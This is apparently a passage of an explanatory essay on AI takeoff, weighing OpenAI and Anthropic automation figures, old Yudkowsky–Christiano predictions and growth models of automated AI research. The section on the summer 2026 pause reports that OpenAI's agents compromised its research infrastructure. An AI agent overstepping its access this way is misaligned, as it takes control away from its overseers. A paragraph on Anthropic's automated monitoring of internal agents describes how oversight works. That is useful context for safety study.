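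Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and assembled complete manuscripts. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which the team fixed by hand. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

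The agents fell short in the research itself. They started from sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough and pointed out many of the faults that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

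Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. However, two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. Both models were also older than Astra, OpenAI's flagship when it announced the intern. The result describes what agents could do in mid-2026, before either company's latest models.

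This result fits OpenAI's claim fairly well. Interns can often carry out a plan but fail to notice that it is hopeless, and OpenAI promised only well-defined tasks. The result also resembles the laboratory Alexander described, where interns do much of the work but cannot replace the professor.

The finding's implications for takeoff depend on how much AI progress requires good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development relies on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-specified score. Agents already do well at improving such scores. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, and in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. If most progress comes from work of that kind, agents with poor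 judgement could still speed it up considerably, and their weakness would matter mainly when a field needed a new direction.

The AI reviewers were consistently harsher on the papers than the agents' decisions seemed to reflect, so a developer might also be able to use AI reviews to train better judgement. But since both papers deserved rejection, nobody can tell from this experiment whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

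### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September the company added a prototype R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work on another Epoch AI scale. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

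Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI both graded themselves, although they used categories from an outside body.

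The scale could account for some of the abruptness of the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which looks like the kind of jump that fast-takeoff thinkers expect. If a third of Anthropic's tasks were similarly difficult and Claude's ability to do them alone improved steadily, all of them would stay at AL3 for months and then reach AL4 at about the same time. The index would jump even though the model had improved gradually. A continuous measure, such as the time horizon, is better for detecting a real break in the trend, and the horizon inside OpenAI showed no break.

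Supervision at AL4 also involves less human oversight than the word suggests. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screened every action, analysing more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases each week went to people. Staff still look at the results of the tasks they assign, but nearly all monitoring during the work is automated.

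### From activity to pace

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index measures Claude's share of the work, which doesn't directly show how much faster the work goes. If Claude's 26% had taken no human time and everything else had gone at its old rate, Anthropic's research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest of the work would raise that figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

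The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest continues as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The table applies the law to research, on the assumption that each part has to wait for the one before it.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it ten times faster | AI does it instantly |
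|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company called this a textbook example of the law. OpenAI expects to run into the limit too. It wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort, that compute may become a tighter limit, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures.

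The table also shows that modest speed-ups early on do not rule out large ones later. Going from 30% to 50% automation barely changes the pace, while going from 80% to 95% can quadruple it. A laboratory could automate its work at a steady rate for years, see little acceleration, and then speed up sharply near the end. This pattern illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that smooth progress can produce an abrupt change in results. Compute still sets a limit, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will take a week whoever designed it.

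Estimates of the actual speed-up have been well below what the activity figures suggest. One claim was that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI's help was worth as much as making the staff work about 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times in research engineering alone. It adds that well-informed Anthropic employees would probably put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

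Anthropic monitors whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report published with that model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. By November, according to Naam, the company expected to reach that threshold soon.

METR has since investigated from inside Anthropic, using AECI, the company's internal index of model capability. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025.

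The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 gain is 0.72, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, close to a doubling. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because it is based on what the models can do rather than on how busy the agents are. The 1.7 figure is also higher than the Redwood author's guess for staff productivity, although the two figures measure different things at different times.

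The evidence for the 80% figure is weak. METR relied on an index that Anthropic built, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. He adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which is usually easier than surpassing them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, but their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. A reader can reasonably accept that Anthropic's progress became faster and remain unsure whether AI caused most of the speed-up or a small part of it.

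Many people shortened their forecasts after METR's report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening inside them. But waiting for an outside check, even a redacted one, was sensible because the companies had an interest in the answer and METR could examine evidence that the public could not.

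### The pause of summer 2026

OpenAI's September post also has data on a developer's attempt to slow down. On 20 July, after learning that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the Hugging Face incident, the company shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for deployment. The compute it used for such training fell sharply. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was to test the new safeguards.

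On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total GPU use in those workloads fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The 85% figure covers the week after the restrictions on Astra, not the two-week pause. Training compute fell during the pause, so a broad halt and a restriction on one model had quite different effects.

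According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, restrictions on one model may move compute to other research without slowing AI development as a whole. A GPU used on an older model probably contributes less to the frontier than one used on the newest, so OpenAI will have lost some progress. But for voluntary restraint to stretch a takeoff over years, the limits would have to cover a developer's compute, not just its strongest model.

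OpenAI said it wants the option to stop because it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement by systems that still act as people intend. It added that safety work might not keep up with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

### Partial automation and the two camps

All three companies' data describe AI that helps build AI, which Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expected. The data are more useful for judging how long partial automation lasts. OpenAI's agents were doing part of its research in January 2026, and in October they still needed people for most long tasks. Yudkowsky had guessed that AI would go from mediocre to great at improving AI in a month, or an hour. If the January agents were already mediocre in his sense, that guess was too short by at least eight months. He could answer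 that they were not, and that the month begins only when an AI can carry out a research project without a person stepping in when it gets stuck, a point that neither company's scale marks.

Christiano predicted that AI would speed up AI development slightly, then significantly, and only later radically. Development at 1.7 times the old pace would fit his middle stage well. It is also compatible with a very fast final stage, as the table of speed-ups shows. Anthropic found no work at AL5 that could be used to measure the pace once people leave the process.

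The data offer a little evidence about whether one project will pull far ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported partial automation within a few months of one another, and the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google differed by less than a factor of two on Naam's figures. Hanson would expect this if know-how leaks. But the two horizons were measured on different tasks, Naam adjusted one of them, and Anthropic has published no comparable figure. Anthropic has urged other developers to report regularly using a shared public method, which would let outsiders see whether the gaps between developers are widening.

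## Old predictions checked against events

Yudkowsky and Christiano made their main predictions years before OpenAI set its dates, so neither could have adjusted them to suit the targets. The predictions that are now old enough to check concern world economic growth, how long AI would take to pass through the human range of ability, a mathematics competition, and how smoothly AI would improve.

### The world economy

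Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so the test has no result yet.

Adam Scholl made this point in an online discussion in September 2025, about a month before OpenAI's livestream. Other participants thought recent history had already counted against Yudkowsky, and Scholl asked what evidence they meant. He remembered the old debate as mostly about the pace of progress once AI was far more advanced than anything in 2025. AI had also not visibly affected world output. By Christiano's measure, then, takeoff had not started, so nobody could have seen that it was slow.

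One reply was that takeoff had begun in a form earlier writers had not modelled. They had pictured it as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but companies built programs that are not AGI yet have abilities most people once thought only AGI could have. These programs already help programmers and mathematicians work faster. The answer was that this reply counts against Christiano, who had expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed drastically, perhaps with the economy growing by 50% a year. If takeoff has begun while the economy looks ordinary, Christiano would call it fast.

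That is a difficulty for the continuous view, and it grows if superintelligence is close. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this was true only when counting back from superintelligence, and that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later by the calendar. If superintelligence is twenty years away, Christiano would have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. If it follows soon after an automated researcher in 2028, there is almost no time left for the years of rapid growth he expected beforehand.

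The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Three years of growth at 3% followed by one at about 83% would double world output in four years without doubling it in any single year. Christiano's definition would count that as a slow takeoff, even though the fourth year would seem fast to almost everyone living through it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to bet on economic growth. In the comments on Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including a four-year doubling of the economy before the world ends. Christiano offered to bet on a weaker event, four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation drove real growth above 10%, and gave it a 25% chance. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%. He would have given higher odds without the 2045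 deadline, but the offer shows that he didn't expect rapid growth by the mid-2020s.

The bet also shows why this part of the dispute is hard to settle. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only once the end of the world looked too close for four years of growth to happen first. Christiano admitted that a bet that pays out just before the end is not very satisfying.

### The village idiot and Einstein

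In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky used a chart of intelligence that placed a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, far above a chimpanzee. He argued that the two men's brains have nearly the same design, and that a chimpanzee could not tell the men apart. The chart had no units. Some readers took it to mean that the gap between the two men is small compared with how far intelligence could rise above Einstein. Others took it as a forecast that AI would cross that gap almost at once.

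In September 2025 someone on X called the chart "completely wrong", and Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that AI had spent less than 7% of its 75-year history on that distance, and that it had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, OpenAI models from 2024. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is much longer than the "weeks or hours" in which he had expected a fast takeoff.

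Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the admission. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his circle being wrong about AI, and he thought they had not publicly faced up to it. Scholl objected that the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, not elapsed time. Shlegeris accepted this and called his own reading sloppy. But Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that Shlegeris had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

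People then disagreed about how wrong the chart was. One person thought it was too early to call it a mistake, arguing that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and that eight months later two of them had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad. If they matched Einstein within another couple of years, the chart would have been roughly right. Someone else replied by citing Yudkowsky's own "weeks or hours" and Scott Alexander's illustration of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and started building a ring around the sun. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute also remembered people there claiming that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Taking several years to reach Einstein's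 level would be much slower than any of these.

Several people proposed explanations for the slow crossing that were consistent with Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. One was that it results from how companies build AI. Language models learn by copying ordinary human writing, which brings them close to ordinary human ability in a single training run. Nobody has a comparable supply of writing by geniuses, so further progress depends on years of research. Another was that these models have mediocre intelligence, since they need far more examples than people do to learn something new, but make up for it with an enormous amount of knowledge. On either account, an AI built differently might cross the gap quickly.

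Another person in the discussion pointed out a problem with the first suggestion. If progress had slowed drastically once developers had used up the easy gains from human text, the time horizon should have risen more slowly afterwards, but it rose somewhat faster.

A simpler explanation is that human ability covers a wide range, and that the similarity of human brains was never evidence against this. The history of computer Go supports this explanation. According to figures Christiano cited in a 2021 transcript of a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Go programs improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2012, after decades of progress through the range of human players, they had reached only the level of a strong amateur.

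Yudkowsky wrongly expected AI to pass quickly through the partial stages that come before fully automated AI research. His error is therefore stronger evidence about that period than about the one after it. He originally pictured one continuous process taking an AI from ignorance to superintelligence. Today, developers train a model for months, and people then spend years finding the improvements that make the next models better. OpenAI's automated researcher is supposed to take over this human research, which is the slow part.

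### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave a more than 16% chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. He never named a higher figure, so Christiano treated his estimate as 16%.

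AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, and systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025. According to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought the event unlikely. Christiano had calculated in advance how much the result should change people's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only about 1.1, because he had put the chance of failure at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%. A commenter thought the winner should gain by a factor of only about 1.05, since neither man had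 put much work into his forecast. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much. He also suspected that people who worked in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would mostly have taken Yudkowsky's side at even higher odds.

Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. It would suggest to him that takeoff depended on engineering effort and social facts more than on a slow, smooth march of larger models. That is a substantial change. With an 8% chance of gold overall, it implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% if it was not:

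- gold and a hard takeoff: 8% × 50% = 4%, and 4% ÷ 30% ≈ 13%
- gold and no hard takeoff: 8% × 50% = 4%, and 4% ÷ 70% ≈ 6%

The odds of a hard takeoff therefore rise by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.125 for OpenAI's announcement of its targets in the earlier illustration. By these numbers, the medal provided about as much evidence as seven such announcements, because it was something an AI had done and few people on Christiano's side had expected it.

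There are good reasons to use a smaller factor. Christiano said in advance that he would change his view less if AI won gold in only some of the four years without solving the hardest problems, and AI won gold in only one of those years. He also listed several parts of the wider dispute that the bet had little bearing on. His claim that progress is continuous applied to crowded fields with a lot of money at stake. Proving theorems by computer had little economic value, and companies had spent so little on it that there was no trend to extrapolate.

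Go fits the same pattern. In a conversation recorded in Christiano et al., Christiano tried to estimate how far AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, had jumped ahead of the trend. Before DeepMind started working on the game, Go programs gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on a lead of roughly ten years, up from his initial guess of five or six. He still considered it weak evidence about AGI because very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind.

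This defence will not apply to automated AI research, because OpenAI has made it the centre of its research programme, its rivals are pursuing it too, and it would be worth a great deal of money. If AI goes abruptly from helping with research to running it, Christiano's theory will have failed in the kind of field he designed it for.

### How smoothly AI has improved

In 2021, Christiano predicted that AI would improve gradually at almost any task people cared to measure, including improving AI without human help. He guessed that the time a system would need to "foom" by itself would halve every year, so a system that needed two hours would come years after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which a system would never foom, however long it ran. A system not far above it would foom quickly.

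Nobody has measured the time to foom. The closest substitutes are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates, and from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
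|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the time horizon grew about 61-fold in 29 months, doubling roughly every five months. METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months. The pace has clearly increased, but the horizon has lengthened through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, rather than in a sudden leap from minutes to months.

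METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. If a developer now made an abrupt advance in long projects, the kind of work an automated researcher would do, METR's chart might not show it.

If the trend instead continued and the 16-hour horizon of March 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by March 2028. An AI that completed half of all six-month software projects would be a plausible candidate for OpenAI's automated researcher. If OpenAI meets its target on time, that alone won't be evidence of a jump, since a steady exponential trend would produce about the same result. This calculation is optimistic, because agents manage much shorter tasks in a laboratory's everyday work than on METR's tests.

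Epoch AI's index is useful because the best models have not yet saturated it. Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch put the recent pace at 14 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Growth in the best score sped up once, in 2024, and then continued at a nearly constant rate for more than two years.

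That steadiness is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of research throughout the industry, Epoch's index should have sped up again by September 2026. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the gains will reach the public frontier later, because the models that Anthropic's agents helped to build take months to train and release.

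Gradualists can claim these curves as a modest success. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that people who like smooth graphs can always find something that rises smoothly, and that world output does so because it adds up more small things than almost any other figure. An index that combines dozens of tests is smooth for the same reason, since a leap on one test barely moves the total. A single doubling of the pace is also far from the chain reaction he described. The curves count most clearly against the idea that AI would go from useless to superhuman in one step, but Yudkowsky had already stopped insisting on that. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and took part in the 2021 exchange, recalled him saying that going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours, or a couple of years if it resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo.

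### Money before AGI

They disagreed more sharply about how much AI would earn before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought incomplete AI was worth little. He compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is therefore "economically almost worthless". He allowed for a strange period of three months to two years in which "half-genius systems" existed, but thought nobody would let them build houses. Cotra replied that companies could make huge gains in work that regulators mostly leave alone, such as chip design, software and logistics.

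Events have favoured Cotra. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By September 2026 it was close to $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's was more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The Axios and Reuters figures come from anonymous sources. The products that bring in this money are incomplete in Yudkowsky's sense. They make mistakes and need supervision, but customers pay for them anyway, above all to write software.

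Investment has risen with revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Most of the recent growth has gone into AI data centres. Christiano had argued that investors would pay for weaker systems before anyone could build the strongest, and they are doing so.

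But Christiano had expected the sums to become much larger. He and his colleagues recorded his guess that by the time AI took over the job of improving AI, making and researching computer hardware and software would account for 10 to 20% of the economy. World output is well over $100 trillion a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly 0.1% of that, and the four companies' capital spending is less than 1%. These figures leave out chipmakers and many other firms that Christiano would have counted, but including them would not bring the total to 10%.

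Whether Yudkowsky's or Christiano's prediction fits better will depend on when takeoff begins. OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year from about $135 billion in the autumn of 2026, it would pass $1 trillion in less than two years and $10 trillion in about four. In March 2028 it would be about $700 billion, or under 1% of world output. If OpenAI's automated researcher started a fast takeoff that month, AI would have made the world richer but not transformed it, much as Yudkowsky expected. If takeoff began in the 2030s, Christiano's prediction would have had time to come true.

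Yudkowsky also thought, with less confidence, that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much. So far he has been right. AI has spread through software development faster than through almost any other kind of work, and world economic growth has not risen.

### A grade from before the targets

In the September 2025 discussion, one person reread part of the 2021 debate and made the quick judgment that Christiano looked "mildly better" than Yudkowsky. Christiano had predicted larger revenue, investment and impact before AGI, which seemed to be on the way and had partly arrived. He had also expected AI's coding ability to improve more smoothly. The Olympiad bet counted against him, as did a remark about Nvidia, the chip company, that had turned out wrong. The same person asked for someone to grade the predictions properly.

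This judgement is more useful than most later ones because it was made too early for anyone in the discussion to be reacting to OpenAI's dates. It is still one reader's impression of part of a long transcript. People have more carefully graded newer forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario that gave dates and numbers.

Yudkowsky is also hard to grade because he avoided confident predictions about the years before takeoff. Cotra described his view of anything between two hours and two years as "who knows", while Christiano ruled out the two hours. A forecast that wide can't be badly wrong, but it earns little credit when something within the range happens. Christiano made more predictions that can be checked, and so far he has done somewhat better on revenue and the smoothness of progress and worse on the Olympiad. Revenue has risen several-fold since September 2025, which strengthens his case.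 Over the same period, AI has taken over much more of the work of AI research while the world economy grew at its usual rate. Further automation of that research without faster economic growth strengthens Yudkowsky's case.

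## Mathematical models of automated AI research

If OpenAI meets its goal for 2028, its supply of researchers will depend on chips and software as well as hiring. The automated researchers could also increase that supply themselves. If they halve the computing that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, all of which can look for the next improvement. Whether that improvement comes sooner or later than the last one depends on how much harder it is to find.

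Economists and AI researchers have modeled this loop mathematically. Their models depend largely on the same quantities, but the data leave the values of those quantities very uncertain.

### The growth rule

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. A common model of self-improvement is

rate of improvement in *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

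The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* sets how the pace changes as AI improves. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, although *A* never stops rising.

As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, this rule can be derived from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

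rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 62%, not 100%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of technology falls over time. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because the number of people has grown too.

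Automation changes *L*. If AI does all the research on a stock of chips *C*, the amount of research labour is *C* × *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more work. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, this is the growth rule with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it.

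Small differences in these numbers have large effects. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, but swapping the two values lowers it to 0.8. The table shows what happens in each case if the first doubling takes six months.

| Growth exponent *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
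| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.2, but no doubling takes less than three months | 3.4 months | 3 months | 38 months |

Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take a decade at *r* = 0.8 and just under three years at *r* = 1.2. The first doubling takes the same time in both cases, so an observer could not tell from it alone which value of *r* applies.

The derivation assumes that machines do all the research, but OpenAI now expects people to supervise its 2028 system. Ord points out that *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence. The equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, which he calls a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

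### Faster than exponential, but finite

With *r* at 1.2 and no minimum doubling time, the rule in the example reaches infinity after about 46 months. Its graph approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. People who use such models expect them to stop fitting before the asymptote, and hope that they describe the growth until then.

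He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without an asymptote. Suppose an AI's ability grows at a rate of 10% a month in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. Its ability would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year and about three trillion-fold in two years, but would still be finite on every date. The growth rule leaves out this possibility because it allows only powers of *A*, and every power above 1 leads to an asymptote.

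Ord's main argument is that a fixed generation time rules out a vertical asymptote. The equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds. Someone has to design a change, train a model with it and put that model to work before the next round can benefit. If every round, or generation, takes at least three months, a year can contain at most four. However large the gain from each round, it is finite, so the total at the end of the year is finite too.

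An asymptote exists only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on, they will then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

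Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to reduce the generation time close to zero. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods of training a model take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's best chip-printing machines could take decades.

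In the last row of the table, each doubling takes at least three months, so growth accelerates until the sixth doubling and is exponential after that. This limit makes little difference to the first ten doublings, which take 38 months instead of 35. But the twentieth doubling comes at about 68 months, almost two years after the unlimited version would have reached infinity.

A minimum doubling time is a stricter assumption than a minimum generation time. An AI that squared its ability every three months, starting from 2, would reach 65,536 within a year. Its growth would be extraordinarily fast despite a fixed generation time and no asymptote. Ord thinks it more plausible that each generation will improve on the last by a roughly fixed proportion. In that case, automation would shorten the generation time to its minimum, and growth would settle into a very fast exponential before eventually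 levelling off.

This result weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for a fast takeoff, which doesn't require infinite growth. Ord himself warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, since each year would then bring a decade of progress.

### The case for an explosion in software alone

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, examined whether an intelligence explosion could happen without any new chips. A common objection to such an explosion is that AI cannot build chip factories quickly. Eth and Davidson assumed that AI could do every task in AI software research and that the stock of hardware then stayed fixed, so all further progress would have to come from better algorithms, training methods and data.

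Eth and Davidson expected a large one-off gain in speed when AI research became fully automated. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so they estimated that the computers used to train a frontier model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected this number to reach millions within a few years. However, the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. As a rough guess, Eth and Davidson suggested that the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months.

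They illustrated what could happen next with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software's efficiency doubles, and the same hardware can run two such AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two AIs will need three months, and if the one after that requires eighteen, four AIs will need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, the two AIs will finish in a month and a half, and later doublings will come faster still. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates whenever each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

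Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r*, but for the software return, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. In Jones's terms, the software return is roughly λ ÷ β, whereas the exponent in the growth rule is 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when either quantity is above 1 and fades when it is below 1, but away from 1 their values differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.2 and the software return is 1.4. Swapping the values of λ and β gives a growth exponent of 0.8 and a software return of about 0.7.

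The software return is useful because people can estimate it before any AI automates research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields were:

| Field | Software return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
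| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

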